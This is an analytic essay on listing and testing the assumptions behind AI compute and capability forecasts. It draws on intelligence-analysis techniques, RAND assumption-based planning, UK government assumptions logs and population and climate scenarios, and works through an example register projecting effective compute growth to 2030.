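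The argument depends most on the second claim, which is weaker than "solid" suggests. The paper notes that training compute has been growing faster than mobile phone use or solar power did at their peaks, which were 2x and 1.5x a year. If anything, that is a reason to expect a slowdown. To show that developers might pay for more growth, the paper notes that wages make up over half of the world's economic output, so automation could be enormously valuable. But that doesn't show that AI companies can collect enough of this value in time to pay for the next data centre. For algorithms, the paper argues only that there is no sign of a slowdown, provided that compute and data keep growing, so this part of the claim depends on the part about compute.

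Numbering claims can make an argument look stronger than it is. The fifth claim, that continued success will discourage investment in rival approaches, relies explicitly on the first three. If compute growth stopped, the second claim would fail, and so would much of the fifth.

Still, a critic can say exactly which claim is wrong, and the authors help by noting, against the fifth claim, that rising costs could push investors towards cheaper alternatives. If progress stalls, they say, much of their research becomes less relevant, but the dangers it addresses also recede. If a different approach takes over, they would have to fundamentally rethink the plan. None of the other three assessments explains so directly what would follow if its premises were wrong.

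The paper's summary lists four background assumptions, while the main text lists five. The summary mentions the fifth, that the present approach will continue, only in a qualifying phrase. Google has invested heavily in that approach.

### How a 2024 projection turned out

A single projection can turn out wrong, whereas a set of scenarios that ranges from a stall to superhuman AI hardly can. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, made a projection for the end of 2026, a date that has now arrived. It projected that, if recent trends continued, some models would by then be trained with 40 to 100 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive models published in 2023, and training methods would be 3 to 20 times as efficient.

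Both ranges seem to come from growth rates given in the same report. Compute growing 4x a year reaches 40-fold in 2.7 years and 100-fold in 3.3 years, so the compute range covers different dates at a single growth rate. The ends of the efficiency range match 2.7 years of growth at 1.5x and 3x a year.

The projection has no stated starting point, and whether the compute part held depends on which one is used. The largest known training run is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

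| Starting point | Compute (FLOP) | Projected for the end of 2026 (FLOP) | Grok 4 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2, the largest model with a disclosed total | 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 to 10^27 | 50x |
| GPT-4, estimated | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 | 25x |
| Google's Gemini Ultra, estimated | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 | 10x |

The projection came true well over a year early if measured from the largest disclosed compute total. But its baseline was the most compute-intensive models, which were GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra according to the best estimates. Measured from those, the largest known run falls short by a factor of at least 1.6 and probably 4. Bengio also warned that estimates for undisclosed models like GPT-4 could be off by a factor of five. The projected range, from 40 to 100, spans only a factor of 2.5, which is narrower than the uncertainty about the baseline.

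An undisclosed larger run may exist. The hardware for one does, since Colossus 2 could in principle finish 2 × 10^27 FLOP in about 40 days. But Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that at least one leading developer has mostly chosen to use its compute in other ways.

The efficiency part of the projection did better. Efficiency seems to have at least tripled since 2024 on nearly any measure, and the true gain is probably above the top of the projected range. At the 6x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, efficiency would have risen about 126-fold in 2.7 years. This comparison is loose because their estimate is based on benchmarks, while the older rates were based mostly on prediction error, and it is unclear which measure the projection used.

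Multiplying the two ranges gives growth in effective compute of between 120-fold and 2,000-fold. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP has only five times GPT-4's compute, but with methods 126 times as efficient, it has 630 times the effective compute, which is within the combined range. The projection can therefore be wrong about compute and still be roughly right about effective compute.

A missed compute projection counts against the assumption that the largest single training run grows 4x a year, and against rules that use the size of a run to identify the most capable models. It does not show that AI progressed more slowly than expected. The Government Office for Science reports that the 50% time horizon on METR's tests rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The miss also does not show that compute mattered less, because developers also use compute for experiments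 and for serving customers, and that use grew enormously.

The projection's conditional wording also limits what anyone can conclude, because events could test only its assumption that recent trends would continue. Bengio offered no projection for the uncertain step from inputs to abilities, and reported that experts variously expected slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. That was honest, but it means there is now no projection to check on the question readers cared about most.

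### Opponents who list what they share

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists points on which two groups with opposing forecasts agree. The AI 2027 team published it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, over decades, as electricity did.

Both groups regard the AI of the time as a normal technology and expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. Both expect models to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, and accept that those models may keep failing at mundane tasks. They also agree that if AI that could match people across the board were developed and put to use in the near future, the consequences would not be normal at all.

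That conditional shows that much of the two groups' disagreement is about whether advanced AI will arrive soon, rather than how disruptive it would be. New benchmark records can't settle that question, since both sides already expect them. Evidence about how well AI handles ordinary work, or how much it speeds up AI research, is more useful.

An obvious weakness of the format is that two groups can agree and both be wrong. But their list includes policies as well as predictions. Both groups favour more transparency from AI companies and more government capacity to follow the industry, and a government could adopt either policy without first deciding whose forecast to believe.

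## Methods for listing and testing assumptions

Because Google DeepMind numbered its claims, critics can say exactly which premise they reject, but numbering doesn't help anyone find premises the writers never noticed. Intelligence analysts and military planners have worked for decades on finding such premises. Population and climate scientists have worked on how to publish useful results that depend on assumptions nobody can verify yet.

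### The key assumptions check

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) teaches its analysts structured techniques for writing out their reasoning in a fixed form that colleagues can examine. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents them as a way to deal with incomplete information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind". Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two veterans of US intelligence, included one of these techniques, the key assumptions check, in their handbook. People in other fields are now adapting the check, according to the excerpt in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021).

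The check has four steps and takes an hour or two. Analysts first write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. Next, they ask why each premise must be true and whether it would stay true under all conditions. Finally, they cut the list to the premises the conclusion needs and consider what information would overturn each one.

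*Key Assumptions Check*, a set of notes, retells the usual teaching example, the hunt for a sniper around Washington in 2002. Investigators were looking for a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. Splitting that description into five assumptions shows that some had better support than others. A credible witness had seen a white van, for example, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 of them. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet, so at least three of the five assumptions were wrong. The example benefits from hindsight. Checking the assumptions would not have identified the blue Chevrolet, but it could have stopped investigators from ruling out everyone who didn't fit the description.

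One standard question, which suits AI particularly well, is whether an assumption could have been true in the past but is less so now. For example, the size of a developer's largest training run was until recently a fair guide to how capable its models were, but Anthropic's disclosures suggest that it no longer is.

IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which follows a 2015 text by Beebe and Pherson, recommends including outsiders in the group. Machine-learning researchers, for example, might list compute, data and algorithms but forget the assumption that Taiwan's chip factories will keep running. The group then sorts the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. Product on Purpose's *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping* keeps unsupported assumptions on the list as key uncertainties that need further research.

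Pherson's rule of thumb is that about one in four key assumptions fails under careful examination. Product on Purpose could not trace that figure to a study, so it is best treated as one practitioner's impression.

Software can do some of the listing. Scott Roberts, a security analyst, had GPT-4 extract the assumptions from a report on North Korean IT workers, and it returned about 30 of varying quality. It often labeled a claim an assumption when the report gave evidence for it elsewhere, because it received the text in pieces. Newer models can read a whole report at once, so this error should be easier to avoid.

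### Directive 203

According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes prompted Congress to require reviews of the quality of intelligence analysts' work. This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007, which sets the US rules on stating assumptions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the current version as *Analytic Standards* (2015).

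Under its third standard, analysts should separate information from their assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the "linchpin of an argument" or fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their minds.

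Most AI projections would fail the last two requirements. "If current trends continue" states an assumption, but not what to expect if the trends stop or how anyone would notice.

ODNI also defines probability words numerically, so "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse how probable an event is with how good the evidence is. When Epoch AI writes that growth "will likely continue to 2030", readers have to guess whether that means 60% or 90%. Another standard requires analysts to explain how their judgments have changed since the last report, as the AI Futures Project already does in its timeline updates.

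The directive's three categories leave no obvious place for an estimate. A training-compute figure, for example, looks like information but may be partly guesswork. RAND, a research institute, met the same difficulty while working for the US Army. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) point out in *Assumption-Based Planning* that the statement "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" has all the characteristics of a fact, even though nobody had counted the tanks directly. They class it as a judgment and treat it as an assumption. Treating a compute figure the same way would be a sensible default for any model whose developer hasn't disclosed it.

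### Assumptions that a plan rests on

Analysts use the key assumptions check to examine a conclusion and RAND's assumption-based planning to examine a plan. Dewar and his colleagues developed assumption-based planning because the Army's long-range planners had been extrapolating current trends to a single most likely future, which worked badly once the Cold War ended.

Planners first list the assumptions behind the plan and pick out the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force significant changes to it. They then identify which assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event, even an unlikely one, would break them within the plan's time horizon. For assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners choose signposts to watch. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

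Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates this with a first date on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the other person is available is load-bearing and quite vulnerable. A forecast of rain is a signpost. Repairing an unreliable car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's is a hedge.

Suppose a health ministry plans to have AI handle most routine paperwork from 2029, at a price no higher than today's. The price assumption is load-bearing, and the shortage of chips makes it vulnerable. Rising rents for AI chips would be a signpost. The ministry could shape the outcome by signing a long contract early, and hedge by continuing to train clerical staff.

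Whether an assumption is load-bearing depends on the plan. When AI will be able to automate coding matters a lot to a software company deciding how many graduates to hire, but much less to a government that wants AI companies to report serious accidents, since it would want those reports on almost any timeline.

Implicit assumptions are the hardest to find and often the most useful. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a draft Army concept for future warfare, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Among the examples they published, only implicit ones were arguably important, such as the assumption that American long-range weapons would work well enough to matter. One explicit assumption was that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces, but the concept would hardly have changed if it fought alone.

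One way to find the assumptions in a plan is to look for choices and ask what the world would have to be like for each choice to be right. A reader can learn more about an army's assumptions from "We will stress offensive operations" than from a promise to produce excellent soldiers, since no army would plan to produce bad ones. In AI policy, applying a rule only above 10^26 FLOP is such a choice. It makes sense if the most dangerous models are also the ones with the largest training runs.

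The method can also help people compare rival plans. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues tried it on a subject where strong emotions and deep uncertainty make the options hard to assess, as they do with AI.

The evidence that assumption-based planning works is mostly anecdotal. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue indefinitely. The head of planning seemed taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and one arrived before the company had finished doing so. Dewar accepts that the surprises a method has prevented are hard to count. The 1993 report proposes judging the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because people can like a method that doesn't help them.

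### The assumptions log

A list made in one afternoon soon goes out of date. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guide to quality in analysis, requires British government analysts to keep their assumptions in an assumptions log, a form of assumption register. The guide first appeared in 2015, after an official review of government models. Each log entry should describe the assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off.

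Best Practice and Impact's draft *Assumptions and decision log guide* includes a more detailed template. These are its main fields.

| Field | What the analyst records |
|---|---|
| Description | The assumption in plain English |
| Basis | Why it matters and why it is reasonable, with links to the evidence |
| Value and range | A number where possible, and a range around it |
| Dependencies | Other assumptions that this one relies on |
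| Location | Where the code or document uses it |
| Reviews | Who checked it inside and outside the organisation, when, and when the next review is due |
| Quality | Red, amber or green |
| Sensitivity | Low, medium or high |
| Risk | Low, medium or high |

Analysts who score the quality of each assumption separately from its effect on the result can work first on the poor guesses that affect the result most. For AI, the dependencies field may be the most valuable. An analyst who halves the assumed growth of compute should see at once that the entry for algorithmic progress depends on it and needs changing too.

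The Government Analysis Function also requires someone other than the analyst to formally check the analysis. That rule addresses a weakness in AI forecasting, where the same few people often choose the inputs, run the model and judge whether its output looks reasonable. The template has no field for signposts, so anyone building an AI register would have to borrow that from RAND.

### Population and climate projections

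Population projections start from an identity:

next year's population = this year's population + births − deaths + net migration

Demographers project each age group using assumed rates of fertility, mortality and migration. The United Nations publishes a medium variant and then changes the assumptions one at a time. Its high and low variants raise or lower fertility by half a child per woman. Other variants hold death rates constant or set migration to zero.

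A difference of half a child per woman has large effects because it compounds over generations. If replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman, then, ignoring migration and changes in mortality, the generation born three generations later is 63% as large as the present one at 1.8 children per woman, 131% as large at 2.3, and 24% as large at 1.3.

Variants show how an assumption changes the result but not how probable the result is. In the UN's 2022 edition, the low and high variants gave roughly 7 and 15 billion people in 2100, while the statistical model gave a 95% range of 8.9 to 12.4 billion. The variants are further apart because they move fertility in the same direction in every country, while in the statistical model some of the countries' deviations cancel. An AI scenario that sets every input to its low value exaggerates in the same way, though probably by less, since a shortage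 of money would slow chips, data centres and research together.

Climate scientists use emissions scenarios to represent human choices. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a separate range of warming for each scenario and did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| Emissions scenario | Warming by 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900 |
|---|---|
| Low | 1.8 °C (1.3 to 2.4) |
| Intermediate | 2.7 °C (2.1 to 3.5) |
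| Very high | 4.4 °C (3.3 to 5.7) |

The range within each row reflects uncertainty about how the climate responds, while the differences between rows come from what people emit. An AI table could have a row for each path of investment, with a range for what that investment would achieve. Readers who disagree about investment could then use different rows of the same table.

This format also makes old projections easier to grade. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 climate projections, published from 1970 onwards, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. So part of the error came from the assumptions about those influences, not from the climate models. Someone could grade an AI projection from 2024 in the same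 way by rerunning it with the compute that developers actually used.

Even in climate science, readers mistake scenarios for forecasts. Many papers described a very high emissions path as "business as usual", and in 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading.

Other features of demography and climate science don't carry over to AI. Conservation of energy and the physics of radiation constrain how the planet responds to carbon dioxide levels that nobody has ever measured directly. No comparable law constrains what a model trained with 10^29 FLOP can do. Scaling laws are the nearest equivalent, but they predict only loss. Demographers and climate scientists also agree on their units (people and degrees), while AI researchers still argue over whether a point on a capability index means the same thing from one year to the next.

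Populations change slowly, too. Most of the people who will be alive in 2045 have already been born, so an error in the fertility assumption takes decades to have its full effect. The inputs to a population projection are also easier to vary separately, because a change in fertility has little direct effect on death rates. In AI, revenue, compute and research affect one another, so varying one at a time can produce combinations that would never occur.

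### Probabilities with and without an assumption

When two people disagree about a forecast, each can give the probability of the outcome twice, once supposing that an assumption holds and once supposing that it fails. These must average out to the person's overall probability:

P(outcome) = P(holds) × P(outcome if it holds) + P(fails) × P(outcome if it fails)

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will do most of software engineers' work by the end of 2030, and Ben thinks the chance is 25%. They consider two assumptions.

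| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that leading developers' compute keeps growing at least 3x a year | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the outcome if it does | 70% | 65% |
| Chance of the outcome if it doesn't | 20% | 15% |
| Chance that AI does as well on company projects as on tests of the same length | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of the outcome if it does | 75% | 35% |
| Chance of the outcome if it doesn't | 45% | 15% |

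Ana and Ben disagree almost entirely about compute. If they learned whether compute would keep growing, the gap between their forecasts would shrink from 35 percentage points to 5 either way. If Ben instead adopted Ana's 80%, his forecast would rise to 55%.

The assumption about company projects matters a great deal to both forecasts, since Ana's moves by 30 points and Ben's by 20 depending on whether it holds. But settling it would still leave them 30 or 40 points apart, so it explains almost none of the difference between their forecasts. Ana and Ben would do better to argue about investment and chip supply than about METR's tasks.

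Readers can also use the equation to infer beliefs that forecasters haven't stated. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance of six years of AI progress happening in two, and an 18% chance if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A single forecaster with both views would have to put the probability of that condition at about 44% or less, because 44% of 18% is already about 8%.

Conditional probabilities don't measure cause and effect. Ben's 15% is low partly because a slowdown in compute would suggest that AI had disappointed its customers. His table doesn't show what a legal cap on compute would do, since a government could impose one while AI was doing very well. Conditional forecasts are also slow to grade, and if compute keeps growing, nobody will ever find out whether the 15% was reasonable.

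For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer. One of the best questions was expected to close the gap by about one point. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. Their disagreement evidently depended on long-run expectations that few events before 2030 would change. Disputes about AI capabilities in 2030 should be easier to resolve, because new data on compute, revenue and test results arrive every few months.

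### Whether structured techniques improve judgment

Intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques long before anyone tested them properly. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a limited sample of intelligence publications and found that the minority using these techniques considered a broader range of outcomes and implications. Some of those publications still left their key assumptions unclear. The comparison can't show that the techniques caused the difference, because more careful analysts may be more willing to use them. RAND suggested controlled experiments.

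Most experiments so far have tested a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list several explanations, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In an early study with 24 participants, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that this made people less likely to favour their first guess, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis. Martha Whitesmith later found no such benefit.

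The most informative test is by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). They asked 50 intelligence analysts to work out the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, a problem with a known correct answer. Half had just been trained in the technique and used it. The other half worked however they liked, and their probabilities were slightly more accurate and came closer to adding up to 100%.

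Simple arithmetic helped far more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. In a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning also made volunteers' forecasts 6–11% more accurate than those of an untrained group.

None of these experiments tested a key assumptions check, and the tribe problem had no hidden premises to find. But they undermine the general claim that following a procedure makes analysts more accurate. A better-supported reason to list assumptions is that it lets other people see and challenge them. For the probabilities themselves, the evidence favours checking them for coherence and averaging them across several forecasters.

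## One AI projection written as a register of data and assumptions

An assumption register is easier to judge once it is filled in. Effective compute makes a good subject because it has only two factors, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, and analysts dispute both. The projection covers the leading training runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. The register combines the fields of a British government assumptions log with RAND's signposts.

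Two of its premises need explanation, and the first is about how long training runs last. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. If that growth continues, runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

The other premise is that nobody agrees to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and Kaplan has offered to collaborate on such measures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move compute away from capabilities research, with an auditor checking how they divide it. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute.

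### The register

The first table gives each statement and its evidence. The spending figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running list of short analyses.

| Entry | Statement | Kind | Source and date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter | Observed | Epoch AI, November 2026 | None |
| Starting size | The largest known run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Estimated | Epoch AI, for a model released in July 2025 | 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 across leading developers |
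| Past compute growth | Training compute for the top five language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 | Estimated | Epoch AI, November 2026 | 4x to 6x |
| Future compute growth | Compute per run grows at a constant rate until the end of 2030 | Assumed | Chosen for illustration | 2x to 5x a year |
| Run length | Other sources of growth make up for runs that stop getting longer | Assumed | Epoch AI, undated | Limit reached between 2025 and 2029 |
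| No agreed slowdown | Companies and governments don't limit training | Assumed | Implied by extending the trend | Holds or fails |
| Past efficiency growth | The compute needed for a given performance fell by a constant factor each year | Estimated | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026, from a 2024 study | 2x to 6x |
| Future efficiency growth | Efficiency keeps improving at that rate | Assumed | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 2x to 6x a year |
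| Independence | Efficiency improves equally fast whatever happens to compute | Assumed | Implied by multiplying the two rates | Fully independent to strongly linked |

The second table covers disputes, effects and signposts.

| Entry | Who disputes it | Effect on the result | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Nobody | None directly | The next quarterly accounts |
| Starting size | Commenters on backslashN's thread, for Anthropic's models | None on the growth factor, fivefold on the final size in FLOP | The size of an Anthropic run postponed to January 2027 |
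| Past compute growth | Anthropic, whose disclosure suggests that outsiders' recent estimates are too high | None, unless it changes the assumed future rate | Totals published for each model |
| Future compute growth | Epoch AI, which expects a slowdown once leading developers use most of the world's chips, unless AI transforms the economy | 39-fold between the ends of the range | Computing power of chips sold each quarter, now growing 2.5x a year |
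| Run length | Epoch AI, which thinks growth could slow but that developers could use more chips instead | Lowers growth of 5x a year to 3.6x if nothing replaces it | Frontier runs that stop getting longer |
| No agreed slowdown | Larsen and Dean, who want one | A one-off cut of about 3.4x in their example | Audited figures for how companies divide their compute |
| Past efficiency growth | Gundlach and colleagues, who tie most of the gain to scale | None, unless it changes the assumed future rate | Experiments with larger models |
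| Future efficiency growth | Epoch AI, whose best guess is 10x a year including post-training | 81-fold between the ends of the range | Compute needed each year to match a fixed score |
| Independence | Gundlach and colleagues; Davidson thinks the effect is small | Lowers the bottom of the range from 256-fold to as little as 71-fold | Efficiency gains measured at a fixed amount of compute |

Only the spending entry is observed data, and it has no direct effect on the result. It shows that a leading developer could pay for a much larger run, but not that the developer will choose to.

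The low end of the compute range, 2x a year, still requires developers to spend about a third more on their largest runs every year. Epoch AI puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49x, which together give compute growth of 5.2x, close to the measured 5x. If spending per run stopped growing, better chips alone would increase compute by about 1.5x a year.

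The starting size does not change the growth factor, but it affects whether that growth is possible. After four years at 5x per year, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would grow to 3 × 10^29, more than the 2 × 10^29 that Epoch AI judged probably feasible by 2030 in a 2024 study. Starting from 10^26, the same growth would reach 6 × 10^28, well below that level.

### Splitting the range

The calculation itself is short:

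growth in effective compute = (compute growth × efficiency growth)^4

With both rates at the bottom of their ranges, the result is (2 × 2)^4 = 256. With both at the top, it is (5 × 6)^4 = 810,000. The high result is about 3,200 times the low one.

The factors multiply, so their contributions to this spread add only on a logarithmic scale. The compute range contributes (5/2)^4 ≈ 39, or 1.59 powers of ten, and the efficiency range contributes (6/2)^4 = 81, or 1.91 powers of ten. On this scale, compute accounts for about 45% of the spread and efficiency for about 55%.

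The same method can show which assumption accounts for most of a disagreement. Suppose Carla expects compute to grow 4.5x a year and efficiency 3x, while Dev expects 2x and 2.5x. Over four years, Carla projects about 33,000-fold growth and Dev projects 625-fold, a gap of 53x. Compute accounts for 82% of that gap on a logarithmic scale. If Dev accepted Carla's compute figure, his projection would rise to about 16,000-fold and the gap would shrink to about 2x. They should therefore discuss investment and chip supply before algorithms.

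Two people can also agree on the total but disagree about what produces it. Someone who expects compute to grow 5x and efficiency 2x gets the same 10,000-fold result as someone who expects the reverse. But if compute stopped growing and efficiency did not slow, the first person's projection would fall to 16-fold and the second's only to 625-fold. They would therefore expect very different results from a limit on chips.

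### When the factors are linked

That last calculation treats efficiency as independent of compute. Bengio and colleagues write that if investment fell, capability gains would depend more on algorithmic progress, which would probably slow too.

Analysts measured the 2x to 6x range while compute was growing 4x to 5x a year, and some algorithms save more at larger scale. A simple way to include this is

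yearly efficiency gain = e × (g / 5)^s

Here e is the efficiency gain when compute grows 5x a year, g is the assumed growth in compute, and s sets how strongly the efficiency gain depends on g. If s is 0, the two are independent. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If s is 0.35 and compute grows only 2x a year, an efficiency gain of 2x falls to 1.45x, and a gain of 6x falls to 4.4x.

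| Assumed rates per year | Four-year growth, independent | Four-year growth, linked |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 2x, efficiency 2x | 256 | 71 |
| Compute 2x, efficiency 6x | 20,736 | 5,700 |
| Compute 5x, efficiency 2x | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute 5x, efficiency 6x | 810,000 | 810,000 |

The link also makes compute the larger source of the spread. Compute's share rises from 45% to 53% when its effect on efficiency is included, so someone who wanted to narrow the range would look at compute before efficiency.

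An s of 0.35 is probably too high for the next four years, because it comes from one unusually large design change. Davidson's made-up example of a design that saves more at larger scale implies an s of about 0.11 and a low end of about 170. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such algorithms only weak evidence against inferring future progress from past progress.

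There is also some evidence of large gains at a fixed scale. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model that took the same amount of compute to train but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. From this, it calculates an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year. But if the newer model learned from the output of a larger one, part of its gain still required a larger training run.

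Researchers may also need compute to find the improvements. A literature review described in Epoch AI's newsletter found that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The formula above leaves this out, so a low s doesn't make efficiency fully independent of compute.

Measurement errors link the factors in the opposite direction, because an analyst who overstates past compute growth understates efficiency growth. Two analysts who divide past progress differently between compute and efficiency would project the same total if both trends continued, but different totals if compute growth slowed.

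The range also reaches its ends only if both factors are extreme at once. If 2x to 5x and 2x to 6x were independent 90% intervals, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% interval would run from about 820-fold to 250,000-fold. A link between the factors like the one in the table would widen that interval.

The figure could exceed 810,000, since combining 5x growth in compute with Epoch AI's best guess of 10x for efficiency gives more than 6 million. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up without faster growth in training compute is another reason to take higher rates seriously, though most of the evidence is redacted.

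### From effective compute to capability

Converting growth in effective compute into a capability gain also requires an assumption about how much each tenfold increase adds. Ho and colleagues' average figure is about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, the range from 256-fold to 810,000-fold implies a gain of 22 to 53 points in four years, or roughly 5 to 13 points a year.

The leading score has risen 14 points a year over the past two years, according to Epoch AI. Even the top of the register's range implies slightly slower progress than that, and the middle implies a sharp slowdown. Anyone who used the range to predict capabilities would be forecasting that slowdown without having argued for it.

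The most likely explanation is that the efficiency range is too low for this purpose. It comes from a study of pretraining loss, while Epoch AI's guess of 10x includes post-training. With compute growing 5x a year, the 10x guess implies a gain of about 15 points a year, close to the recent trend. Neither match is exact, because the 9-point figure comes from a few Llama models and may not hold for newer ones.

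Readers can still infer little about particular jobs from an index score. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates only on benchmarks where models are already making progress, because other tasks have no trend to extend.

### Objections to separating data from assumptions

A figure can serve as data in a dispute if both sides accept it, even if it rests on assumptions. The register's figure for past compute growth is itself an estimate, but Carla and Dev can treat the 5x trend as data while they argue about the future. If one of them questions it, the guesses behind it need their own entries. One objection is that the distinction between data and assumptions is false because the data already contain assumptions. This is a valid objection to registers that label every published number "data" without examining the assumptions behind it.

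Readers also drop the conditions on a projection. The introduction to *AI in 2030* states that compute can keep scaling "as long as investment keeps growing", but the bold heading on growth in its executive summary omits that condition, and many readers stop at the summary. An author can make conditions harder to drop by putting the condition and the number in the same sentence, and by giving two numbers under different conditions. A journalist can still quote half the sentence, but will find it harder to present one of two results as the forecast.

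Two of the register's nine entries produce the whole original range, and they can be easy to miss in a long list. Sorting the entries by effect solves most of this problem, and a short version could keep only future compute growth, future efficiency growth and the link between them. But the order depends on the ranges the author chose, so a critic should check those ranges before accepting it. For example, if efficiency could improve anywhere from 2x to 50x a year, which is Epoch AI's 80% interval, it would account for 78% of the spread instead of 55%.

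The most serious complaint about "if trends continue" is that it protects an author from ever being wrong. That is true of this projection, because once the two growth rates are given, the result is just multiplication. To make a claim that could turn out wrong, the author also has to state how likely the rates are and when anyone can check them. If compute grows 2x to 5x a year from a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run at the end of 2028 should be between 2 × 10^27 and 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP. An author who called that range very likely would lose credibility if no run had passed 10^27 FLOP by then.

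Checking the rest would require companies to publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI and how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic has published its first set. Such figures could help explain a missed projection by showing whether a company lacked compute or used it for something else.

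### A three-sentence summary

A summary of this register could read as follows, with an invented probability.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and a 2024 study found that training efficiency improved 2x to 6x a year. If compute grows 2x to 5x a year from the end of 2026 and efficiency improves 2x to 6x a year, effective compute will grow between 256-fold and 810,000-fold by the end of 2030. The low figure could be about 70-fold if efficiency gains depend on growing compute. We think there is an 85% chance that compute will grow at least 2x a year, and we will lower that probability if the computing power of chips sold grows more slowly than 2x a year for a full year.

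The estimates come first, then the conditional result, then the authors' forecast. An editor with room for only one sentence should use the conditional result, because only that sentence contains both the result and the conditions.
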